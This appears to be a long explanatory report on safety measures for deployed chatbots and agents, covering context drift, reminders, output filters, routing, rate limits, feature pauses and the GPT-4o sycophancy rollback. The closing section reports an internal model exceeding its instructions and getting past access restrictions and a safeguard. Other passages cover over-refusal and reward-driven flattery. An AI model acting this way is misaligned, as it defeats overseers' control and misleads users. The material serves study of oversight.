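Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

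The team compared 23 models at up to 12 points in one session of 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen of the models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning training predicted the size of the gap. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6's gap stayed near zero.

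Claude produced the original session, so most of the 23 models were reading another model's transcript and may have been copying its style. The wider test on all 57 sessions partly addresses this concern because it includes the Codex sessions. Transcripts from unrelated real sessions also affected the models about as much as the actual history did. Almost any kind of ordinary agent work seems to produce this effect, but the same amount of filler does not.

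The drift also came early. In the wider test, which used Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then shrank slightly. When the beginning of one session was examined more closely, some models drifted almost at once and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. A turn limit set far into a session would come too late to prevent most of this drift, or the early decline that Salmani and Lewis found under pressure from a user.

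Compaction made almost no difference. Across the 169 events, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 range that the team had decided in advance was too small to matter. This fits the result for unrelated sessions, since a summary of coding work is still text about coding.

The size of the drift is less certain than its timing. The average gap across the 57 sessions was only 0.165 points on the three-point scale. When Ding and colleagues brought in judges from other developers, the judges agreed on which models drifted more but not on whether the average gap was above or below zero.

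A stated preference for Python is also harmless. The practical effects were mixed. When asked for a single command and nothing else, four older Anthropic models broke that format more often after a real session than after filler, by 18 to 53 percentage points. But real history helped three models choose the details of their next action when they were continuing the same task, though this benefit was less certain when missing or unreadable actions counted as failures. The history helped because it contained file paths and error messages the models needed, and ending the session would discard that information along with the drift.

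### Reminding the model

A developer can also keep the existing context and add to it. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. It states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then demonstrates a one-line answer to a request for a command. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 on the five questions without the insertion and 2.91 with it. The effect was still there about 100 messages later.

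Part of this gain had little to do with the anchor's statements about the assistant. The team also tried three placebos in the same four-message form, one each about numbered lists, unit conversions and headings for notes. These scored 2.16, 2.00 and 1.90, so an unrelated interruption produced between a quarter and a half of the improvement. In a separate test, the anchor improved compliance with strict output formats other than commands by 8.1 percentage points, no more than a placebo did.

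Stating the anchor's instructions twice, once before the session text and once just before the question, scored 2.99. So the anchor is no better than ordinary repetition, though it needs only one insertion. Restating the session's original goal worked poorly, and the effect faded with distance.

The anchor also nearly supplies the test's answers, because it tells the model that it has no aesthetic preferences and several questions ask about preferences. A high score shows that a recent instruction can override the accumulated context on that subject. A developer who wanted a reminder to restore refusals of harmful requests would have to test that separately, preferably with persistent users.

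If reminders help, the developer has to decide when to insert them. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared reminders on a fixed schedule with reminders triggered by measured drift. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 14 turns (28 messages) each.

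After every four messages, four judge models rated how strongly the student's replies showed 18 symptoms, giving a total from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had largely stopped behaving as described. Scheduled reminders came after the 8th, 16th and 24th messages, while the others came whenever the score had moved more than about 4 points from its starting value. Some reminders repeated the whole description of the student, and others were two sentences telling the model to remember it.

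| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description | When drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

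Sending reminders only after drift was detected had no reliable advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues suggest that a triggered reminder is always late, since the behavior must change noticeably first. Triggering also used more reminders, with four or five in the typical conversation compared with three on the fixed schedule. A developer who only wants to repeat the same text doesn't need to monitor for drift.

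Monitoring helped much more when it determined the reminder's content. For the tailored correction, another model read the latest messages and the symptom ratings, then wrote two to four sentences on what the student was showing too much or too little of. The 87% figure probably overstates how well this method works, because the correcting model saw ratings on the same 18 items, from the same judges, that the researchers used to measure success. The team also never tried tailored corrections on a fixed schedule.

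No reminder stopped the drift completely, whereas the anchor in *ContextEcho* seemed to last. One difference is that Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after a single reply, while the anchor stayed in the context. Another is that the anchor returns a model to the manner it learned in training, while the student's role requires a different manner, and assigned characters tend to fade anyway. A safety rule that training already supports may be easier to restore than one that exists only in the system prompt.

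### What a fresh chat forgets

A hard stop removes the model's drifted replies and everything the user has said. This is a small nuisance for someone looking up flights, but it is more serious when a person mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat and asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines in the next. OpenAI pointed out in May 2026 that such a later conversation may appear harmless without the earlier one. A short turn limit means the model loses context more often, because it splits one long conversation into many.

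To close the gap, OpenAI introduced safety notes called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning generates them, and they cover only serious risks of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary and how long to consider it.

In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, they improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% safe responses to 60%, which leaves 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe.

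The gains came from training as well as the summaries. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that build up over a conversation and to use the summaries carefully, so the update changed the model's weights as well as its context. Training probably contributed more than the summaries to the improvement within a single conversation, since the earlier messages were still in the context.

Summaries of this kind work well with a turn limit because they keep the user's warning signs and can leave out the model's earlier concessions, which a reset should remove. However, a mistaken summary could make later chats needlessly guarded. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences when it added the summaries to everyday chats.

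### Reminding the user to stop

A prompt to take a break is the mildest alternative to a hard stop, and California now requires one for some users. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025). The law covers companion chatbots, and its break requirement applies to users whom the operator knows to be minors. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to show these users a clear notice by default at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The notice must remind them to take a break and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, that the chatbot is not human.

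Adults have less protection of this kind. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that an operator must tell adults they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, but must show the three-hour notice only to users it knows are minors. It has no duty to show the notice to a user whose age it doesn't know.

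Three hours is long compared with the conversations in the experiments on drift. At one turn every two minutes, a user could take 90 turns before the first notice, and Roose's two-hour chat with Bing would have ended without one. The interval seems better suited to limiting overuse than to dealing with a model whose behavior changes during a conversation.

A break doesn't reset the model, because the old context is still there when the user returns to the same chat. An operator could make the break more useful by offering a new chat that carries over a safety summary, or by repeating the model's instructions to it during the break.

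The law's reporting rules won't show whether the notices persuade young people to stop chatting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including the number of times they referred users to crisis services. That number doesn't measure how many users took a break. An operator could find out by randomly assigning users to see the notice after one, two or three hours and comparing how long each group kept chatting.

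## Filtering, rerouting and rationing the model's output

An output filter depends on what the model has written, unlike turn limits and break notices, which depend on how long a conversation has run. It can leave most conversations alone, provided it can distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones.

### How a filter reaches a decision

After the model writes a reply, the software passes it to a classifier, often a smaller model trained on examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless. The classifier returns a score, for example between 0 and 1, which is higher for text that resembles the harmful examples. If the score is above a threshold the developer chose in advance, the software blocks the reply, replaces it with a standard message, or queues the conversation for a person to review. Otherwise, the user gets the reply. An input filter checks the user's message in the same way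 before the model answers.

A reply can look harmless alone but harmful next to the question it answers, so a classifier that reads only the reply may miss the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper on misuse filters, compares separate input and output classifiers with a system that reads the whole exchange. A service can also set different blocking thresholds for different users. OpenAI, for example, applies stronger automatic blocking to minors and people who aren't logged in.

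Besides classifiers, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists reasoning models, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, as detection tools. Trained reviewers then read the flagged activity in context, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation, or ban the account. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

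### Why most flags are wrong

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Recall measures the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and precision measures the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Suppose a service handles 1 billion messages and 0.01% of them, or 100,000, are truly at issue. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 95,000 real cases and misses 5,000. But the rest number 999.9 million, so it also flags about 10 million harmless messages, and fewer than 1% of its flags are right. In general:

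precision = (recall × share at issue) ÷ (recall × share at issue + false alarm rate × share not at issue)

Here the filter correctly flags harmful messages at a rate of 0.000095 of all messages and wrongly flags harmless ones at a rate of about 0.01, roughly a hundred times higher. For half of the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,500.

The 0.01% figure is realistic. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contained indications of suicidal thoughts or intent. At 0.05%, about 4.5% of the messages flagged by the same filter would be correctly flagged. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that it had to "tolerate some false positives" to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where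 even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The table shows how one classifier might perform on the same billion messages at four thresholds. All the error rates are invented.

| Threshold | Real cases caught | Harmless messages flagged | Real cases missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 50 million (5%) | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Low | 95% | 10 million (1%) | 5,000 | 0.9% |
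| High | 80% | 1 million (0.1%) | 20,000 | 7% |
| Very high | 50% | 100,000 (0.01%) | 50,000 | 33% |

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its classifiers had underestimated the severity of some content, and said it was tuning the thresholds. This corresponds to moving up a row in the table. It helps if the missed replies scored just under the old threshold. If the classifier scored them about the same as ordinary conversation, any threshold that caught them would also block a lot of ordinary conversation, and the developer would have to retrain the classifier. Neither fix changes the assistant's own weights.

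The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged message. Let *M* be the harm that acting on a real case would prevent, and *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that a flag is right, acting is worthwhile when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless block, blocking is worthwhile once *p* is above about 1%. A needless suspension harms an innocent user much more than a needless block. If a miss is only three times as bad as a needless suspension, suspending the account is worthwhile only once *p* is above 25%. A classifier may therefore be accurate enough for adding a helpline number to a reply but far too inaccurate for suspending accounts.

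Human review is slow at these volumes. Spending one minute on each of the 10.1 million flags in the first example would take one person about 21,000 eight-hour days. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that is responsible for going through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

A second classifier, more accurate but more expensive to run, can recheck the flagged messages. If it kept 95% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones, about 90,000 real cases and 100,000 harmless messages would remain, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. The second classifier would read only 1% of the traffic. These figures assume that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since they will often misclassify the same messages.

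Retraining the model also changes how well a filter on its replies performs. Suppose the model at first answers all 100,000 sensitive messages badly, and after retraining answers only 10,000 of them badly. If the filter's error rates stay the same, it goes from blocking about 105 harmless replies for every bad one to blocking about 1,050, because there are still 10 million false alarms. A developer who improves the model should therefore reconsider the filter's threshold, and perhaps whether the filter is still worth having.

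### What current filters catch and what they cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tests four filter systems on how often attackers got past them, how much computing they needed, and how often they refused ordinary requests. The version built for public use has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple calculation on activations the model has already produced, so it adds very little computing. The second combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the exchange. This version was the most robust of the four and needed the least computing.

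The researchers measured robustness as the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand test queries, because some test campaigns involved many more queries than others. They counted only queries from testers whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Otherwise, many harmless queries from testers who weren't really trying could have made a system look stronger than it was.

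The refusal rates come from each system's first week of real traffic. Misuse is so rare that almost all of these refusals are probably false alarms, so the refusal rate is a good estimate of the false alarm rate. The paper calls the rate for the public version "acceptable". That may be true on average, but a biologist will set off false alarms in a biological weapons filter far more often than a novelist will.

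*BioFirewall* (2026) gives some idea of the downside in biology. It had three Claude models screen biological sequences, some toxins and some harmless, and recorded how often each model refused to engage.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused toxins at similar rates, with overlapping margins of error, but Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences almost six times as often. Evidently, a model can be cautious about toxins without wrongly refusing so many harmless sequences. The rates alone don't show whether these refusals come from the models' training or from filters around them, but a biologist loses the same work either way.

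A refusal also doesn't prove that anything detected the hazard. *BioFirewall* treats refusal as a policy response that correlates with hazard. Counting refusals as detections changes the measured detection rate by about a factor of ten, so results for two filters are comparable only if both use the same rule.

The best-sounding figure for a current filter comes from Anthropic, which said in June 2026 that Fable 5's new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use one technique already known from an earlier report. The figure does not estimate how well the classifier would block techniques nobody has reported yet.

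Outside tests of whole products have found worse results. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some were worse in the new version. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parent received no alert.

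Explicit statements should be the easiest for a classifier to recognize. But OpenAI says it uses both automated detection and human reviewers to alert parents to acute distress, so the classifier may have worked and a later step may have failed. Outside testers can't see the individual steps. They can establish that the protection as a whole didn't work, which is what matters to a parent, but not which step the developer needs to fix.

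### Sending a message to a stricter model

Routing makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was starting to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models like GPT-5-thinking. The company's reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, is that this model applies safety guidelines more consistently.

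The trigger soon became broader. According to The Decoder, Turley later said it covered any conversation that turned to "sensitive or emotional topics". ChatGPT told users about the switch only if they asked. A user named Lex examined the system and reported that it often redirected harmless emotional or personal messages. Questions about the model's persona or awareness also triggered a switch. Critics called the practice patronizing and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

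One user's tests can't establish how often this happened, and OpenAI gave no error rate. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been deliberate. In the *Assistant Axis* experiments, messages that disclosed distress or pressed the model about its inner experience moved it out of its normal role. A developer who knew this might well want a more stable model to answer such messages.

The complaint about secrecy is stronger. With a notice, users would know why the tone had suddenly changed and could report mistakes, which the developer could use to tune the classifier. The best argument against a notice is that it shows people testing the filter where its limits are. That concern is fair when the subject is weapons, but it hardly applies when someone is writing about a breakup.

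Routing also passes the earlier conversation to the stricter model, including any replies in which the first model had already drifted. In *ContextEcho*, most of the models were given a transcript that another model had produced, and most of them still drifted. It would be worth testing the stricter model on conversations that have already gone wrong, since it will often receive them.

### Ending chats and pausing accounts

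On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced a more forceful measure. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the safeguards were to start rolling out within weeks.

The same announcement included milder restrictions. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even if the information is available elsewhere online, and will not reconstruct an attack. It will still discuss how attacks affected victims and communities. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even without any sign of violent intent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's post at length, adds that ChatGPT will be more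 careful with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats contain warning signs.

Ending a chat because of its subject avoids the main weakness of a turn limit, which interrupts everyone at the same point. But as with a turn limit, the user can get around it by opening a new chat. The account pause is meant to prevent this, as are protections that carry over between chats, such as the safety summaries OpenAI introduced in May.

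Waiting for several ended chats also protects users from random errors. If the filter wrongly ends 1% of harmless chats, a person who has 20 harmless chats in a month has about an 18% chance of losing at least one, but only about a 0.1% chance of losing three or more. This assumes the errors are independent, which they won't be for many people. Someone writing a crime novel or studying a massacre will bring up violence in chat after chat, and a classifier that misreads one of those chats will probably misread the others. Requiring repeated flags does little for that person, who needs a reviewer or an appeal. OpenAI says users can appeal its enforcement decisions.

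It is too early to say how well the new measures work. As Bot Mutiny points out, OpenAI's post doesn't define the warning signs or give the number of chats ended or accounts paused. OpenAI also says it is still working out how to recognize warning signs reliably and when to intervene. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no breakdown or earlier figure for comparison. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The most useful number in it would be the share of ended chats that human reviewers later judged harmless.

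### Rationing use

A rate limit doesn't need a classifier because it counts messages regardless of their content. It works against harm that requires volume. For example, at one scam message per reply, an account limited to 50 replies a day would take 200 days to generate 10,000 different messages.

Rate limits also make the other safeguards more effective by giving them time. The most that an abusive user can obtain before the developer intervenes is:

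maximum replies = daily limit × days until the account is closed × number of accounts

If each account is limited to 50 replies a day and a review takes two days, one account can get at most 100 replies before the review ends. A rate limit isn't enough by itself because one person can use several accounts. OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones.

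Limits help less against a person who needs only one harmful answer. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it, a person who makes 1,000 attempts in a day has a 63% chance of getting it. A limit of 50 attempts a day cuts that to 5%, but the chance rises to 78% over a month. The limit delays the harm, which is worthwhile if the developer notices the attempts in the meantime.

A rate limit offers almost no protection when a single reply can harm an unsuspecting user. A person in crisis may receive a terrible answer on the third message of the day, long before reaching any limit.

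### Misuse and mistakes

In misuse, the user wants the harmful output, as the scammer did, and the model provides it. In the other kind of misbehavior, the model does something the user neither wanted nor expected, as it did with the person in crisis.

A filter may be the right permanent tool against misuse. The same information about a toxin can be appropriate for one customer and dangerous for another, so no single trained behavior suits both. A filter can have different settings for different customers, and the developer can tighten it within days when a new threat appears. But people who want the harmful output will keep looking for weaknesses, so the filter will probably catch a smaller share of harmful outputs in use than it did in tests before release.

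In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the pause as one of several voluntary safety measures, and WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that it will last until the company has better internal systems to flag harmful use. If a model is capable enough, even a few missed cases of misuse could be too many. Withholding the model from the public doesn't depend on recognizing misuse and, unlike a rate limit, prevents the public from getting even one harmful reply, but it also makes harmless users wait.

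Amodei draws much the same distinction between the two kinds of problem. He writes that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing to hold it back. Anthropic's actions follow this division. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend).

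Filters are a weaker remedy for behavior the user didn't seek. Blocking a cruel reply to a suicidal person prevents one harm but leaves the person without an answer when they need a good one. A good answer has to come from a model, so routing the conversation to a better model is better than blocking, and retraining is better still if it works.

Stopping an agent is often enough, because a half-finished task usually does less harm than deleted files. OpenAI monitors its Astra models for signs that an agent may have misread its instructions while handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the system then pauses or ends the session. After a pause, the user can usually read the findings, compare them with their request, and let the agent continue. Monitoring continues, so the session may be paused again.

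This arrangement relies on the user and the developer wanting the same thing. The user knows what the instructions meant and can correct a false alarm in a minute, whereas OpenAI could never safely let users override a flag on a request for a weapon. OpenAI says a flag doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. If OpenAI recorded how often users chose to continue, it could roughly measure the monitor's precision, though some people will click through without reading.

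For business customers' software, the monitor covers only some types of request and runs alongside the agent rather than approving each step first, so an agent may finish a harmful action before the session stops. In some cases, such as on mobile devices, the session ends without a detailed explanation, and OpenAI advises the user to check the work the agent has already done.

All of these measures work only when the failure is rare and easy to recognize. Flattery can affect a large share of replies, and a classifier would have trouble separating it from ordinary warmth, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also block much of the service. OpenAI therefore had few options when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it withdrew the update.

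## Pausing a feature or withdrawing a model

Withdrawing an update also removes its improvements. If only one function is faulty, the developer can switch it off and leave the rest of the service running. Google, xAI and Character.AI tried this between 2024 and 2026, with very different results.

### Three feature pauses

| Service | Date | What changed | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | February 22, 2024 | Google paused images of people | All users |
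| Gemini | August 28, 2024 | Google announced their return, with a new image model | Paying subscribers first, in English |
| Grok | January 9, 2026 | Image generation and editing on X became a paid feature | Non-paying users of X |
| Grok | January 14, 2026 | X announced a block on editing photos of real people into revealing clothing | All users of Grok's account on X |
| Character.AI | October 29, 2025 | The company announced a limit of two hours a day on open-ended chat, to be lowered over the following weeks | Users under 18 |
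| Character.AI | November 25, 2025 | Open-ended chat ended | Users under 18 |

Three weeks after Google's chatbot Gemini began generating images of people, users noticed historical errors, such as ethnically diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It said the model had also become more cautious than intended and was refusing some harmless requests.

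The pause worked well as an emergency measure. Gemini's text answers don't depend on drawing people, so most of the service was unaffected, and users could still ask for pictures of landscapes or animals. But although Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said within days that he hoped to restore the feature in a couple of weeks, it took six months. A pause that does little harm over two weeks may do much more over six months, so a developer should allow for a late repair when deciding how much to switch off.

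Google restored pictures of people using a newer image model, Imagen 3, so new weights were part of the repair. It still barred Gemini from making photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of minors. These rules guard against misuse, which is a separate problem from the historical errors and which a more accurate image model doesn't solve.

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people misused Grok's image editing on the social network X to make women, and sometimes children, look undressed or nearly so in photographs. The first restriction was a paywall. It reduced the number of people who could make such images, and payment records make an abuser easier to identify. But paying users could still make them, and the paywall didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. Five days later, a second restriction limited the content of edits, whether or not the user paid.

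Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing sexualized images, but the chatbot still produced them in most of the tests, even after the journalists said the person pictured did not consent.

The restriction held best on the most visible route to the model, which may not be enough. Suppose 70% of abusive edits come through public replies on X and the rest through an app. Completely blocking edits in public replies would remove at most 70% of the abuse, or only 35% if half of the blocked users moved to the app. As long as the model will still make these edits, each route needs its own restriction. Retraining the model to refuse them would cover every route that uses the new weights, though determined users would still look for ways around the refusal.

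Character.AI, whose users talk with fictional characters, never brought open-ended chat back for minors and offered them interactive stories instead. The company cited questions about how such chat might affect teenagers even when its content controls worked perfectly. If the harm comes from the long, intimate exchange itself, retraining the model to give better replies won't remove it. The two-hour limit reduced minors' exposure, and ending the chats removed it for every minor the company could identify.

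Identifying minors is a weak point. Suppose a service has 10 million users, a tenth of them minors, and its age check correctly identifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults as minors. The service then restricts 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults, and leaves 100,000 minors with full access. A third of the restricted users are adults, who then have to prove their age.

A restriction also applies only to the service, not to the underlying model. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Disney opened the bidding for a license to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. The technology will probably remain in use under license, but a new operator would have to decide again whether to admit minors. Ending a feature also protects young people only if they don't find the same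 thing elsewhere, and the advocacy group warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had no single feature to switch off when an update to GPT-4o misbehaved in April 2025. It started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Over the next two days it monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI said that besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

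Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, aiming to reduce much of the harm quickly. The change left the model's tendency to flatter in place but added instructions to counteract it. OpenAI published no measurement of how much this helped, and the prompt was in place for less than a day before the next step began.

On Monday, April 28, OpenAI started returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Some users were presumably still getting the faulty version during that time, so the new prompt remained useful. Once the rollback had taken the faulty version out of service, OpenAI no longer had to rely on the prompt to restrain the tendency that the update had introduced.

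The full release had lasted about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a short delay exposed a great many people.

### How separate improvements can combine into a fault

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more prone to flattery.

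One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 80 points and a flattering one 50, while user feedback gives the candid reply 50 and the flattering one 90. The training procedure adds the two scores according to the weight of each signal:

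total reward = weight of main signal × main score + weight of feedback × feedback score

| Weight of main signal | Weight of feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 74 | 58 |
| 60% | 40% | 68 | 66 |
| 40% | 60% | 62 | 74 |

If two changes each lower the main signal's weight by 20 percentage points, the candid reply still gets a higher reward than the flattering one under either change alone. With both changes, the flattering reply gets the higher reward, so training makes flattery more likely. A developer who tests each change only on its own would not see the problem.

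Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. Three changes can combine in four ways, counting combinations of two or more, but ten can combine in 1,013. The practical alternative is to test the finished model thoroughly. OpenAI did test the finished model, but missed the fault because of what its tests measured.

OpenAI also saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Pausing the memory feature would therefore have been a poor substitute for the rollback.

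### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Staff experienced in designing model behavior talked to the model. Safety tests mainly covered direct harm by a malicious user, and also bad answers in serious situations involving suicide or health. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions.

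The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked flattery. The safety tests didn't cover it either, since they focused on malicious users and a flattered user usually isn't malicious. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test results were also good, but they were weaker evidence than they seemed. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that learns to earn more thumbs-up ratings by flattering people will score better on that measure. Testing more users or running the test for longer would have made the result more precise without revealing the fault. A better test would have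 measured something that training had not rewarded, such as whether the model corrected users who were wrong.

Some staff who talked to the model felt its behavior was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call."

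The reasoning was understandable, because impressions are often wrong and a developer that acted on all of them would release very little. But the numbers showed only that users liked the replies, and the testers were uneasy about whether the replies were good. When the two kinds of evidence conflict, writing a test for whatever bothers the testers would take a few days and be much less disruptive than a rollback.

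OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for flattery and might let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected a subtle effect, but it promised to announce even small updates in future. An announcement helps users connect a sudden change in behavior to a new version, which makes the cause quicker to find.

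### What a rollback needs

A rollback can only restore the earlier version's behavior. If a new version misbehaves in 5% of replies and the old one in 1%, going back removes 80% of the failures. If the old one misbehaves in 4%, going back removes only 20%, and users still lose every improvement in the update. The developer therefore needs to run the same tests on both versions, including one for the new fault, which may never have been measured in the old version.

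OpenAI described the earlier GPT-4o as having "more balanced" responses than the faulty update, which doesn't mean that it never flattered anyone. The company had already been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while. The Raine family's allegations, which OpenAI denies, also concern conversations from before the April 24 update. If the allegations are true, returning to an earlier GPT-4o could not have fixed the problem they describe.

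OpenAI treated the rollback as the first step of the repair. It planned to change its training methods and system prompts, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, because the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. That could help people who prefer a warmer or cooler tone, but someone who needs correcting may well choose the personality that agrees with them.

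### Pausing a long-running model inside OpenAI

Rolling back a model means giving up any ability that earlier models lack. In 2026, OpenAI had a model with such an ability, a general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In May, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes what happened when a limited number of staff used the model internally under monitoring.

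In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead, it followed the contest's rules, which required submitting results on the public site GitHub, and got around restrictions meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on submitting when they met the restrictions.

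OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leaked method was harmless, and even useful to the contest. A leak of private data would have been serious, because pausing a model doesn't retrieve what it has already published.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. A safeguard blocked the first attempt, but the model got around it. The model described what it was doing in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. This made the behavior easier to diagnose, but monitoring can't rely on every model to describe its actions this way.

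The existing safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, blocking some actions and requiring approval for others. OpenAI concluded that every step in a long task can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. A filter that checks one chat message at a time has the same weakness.

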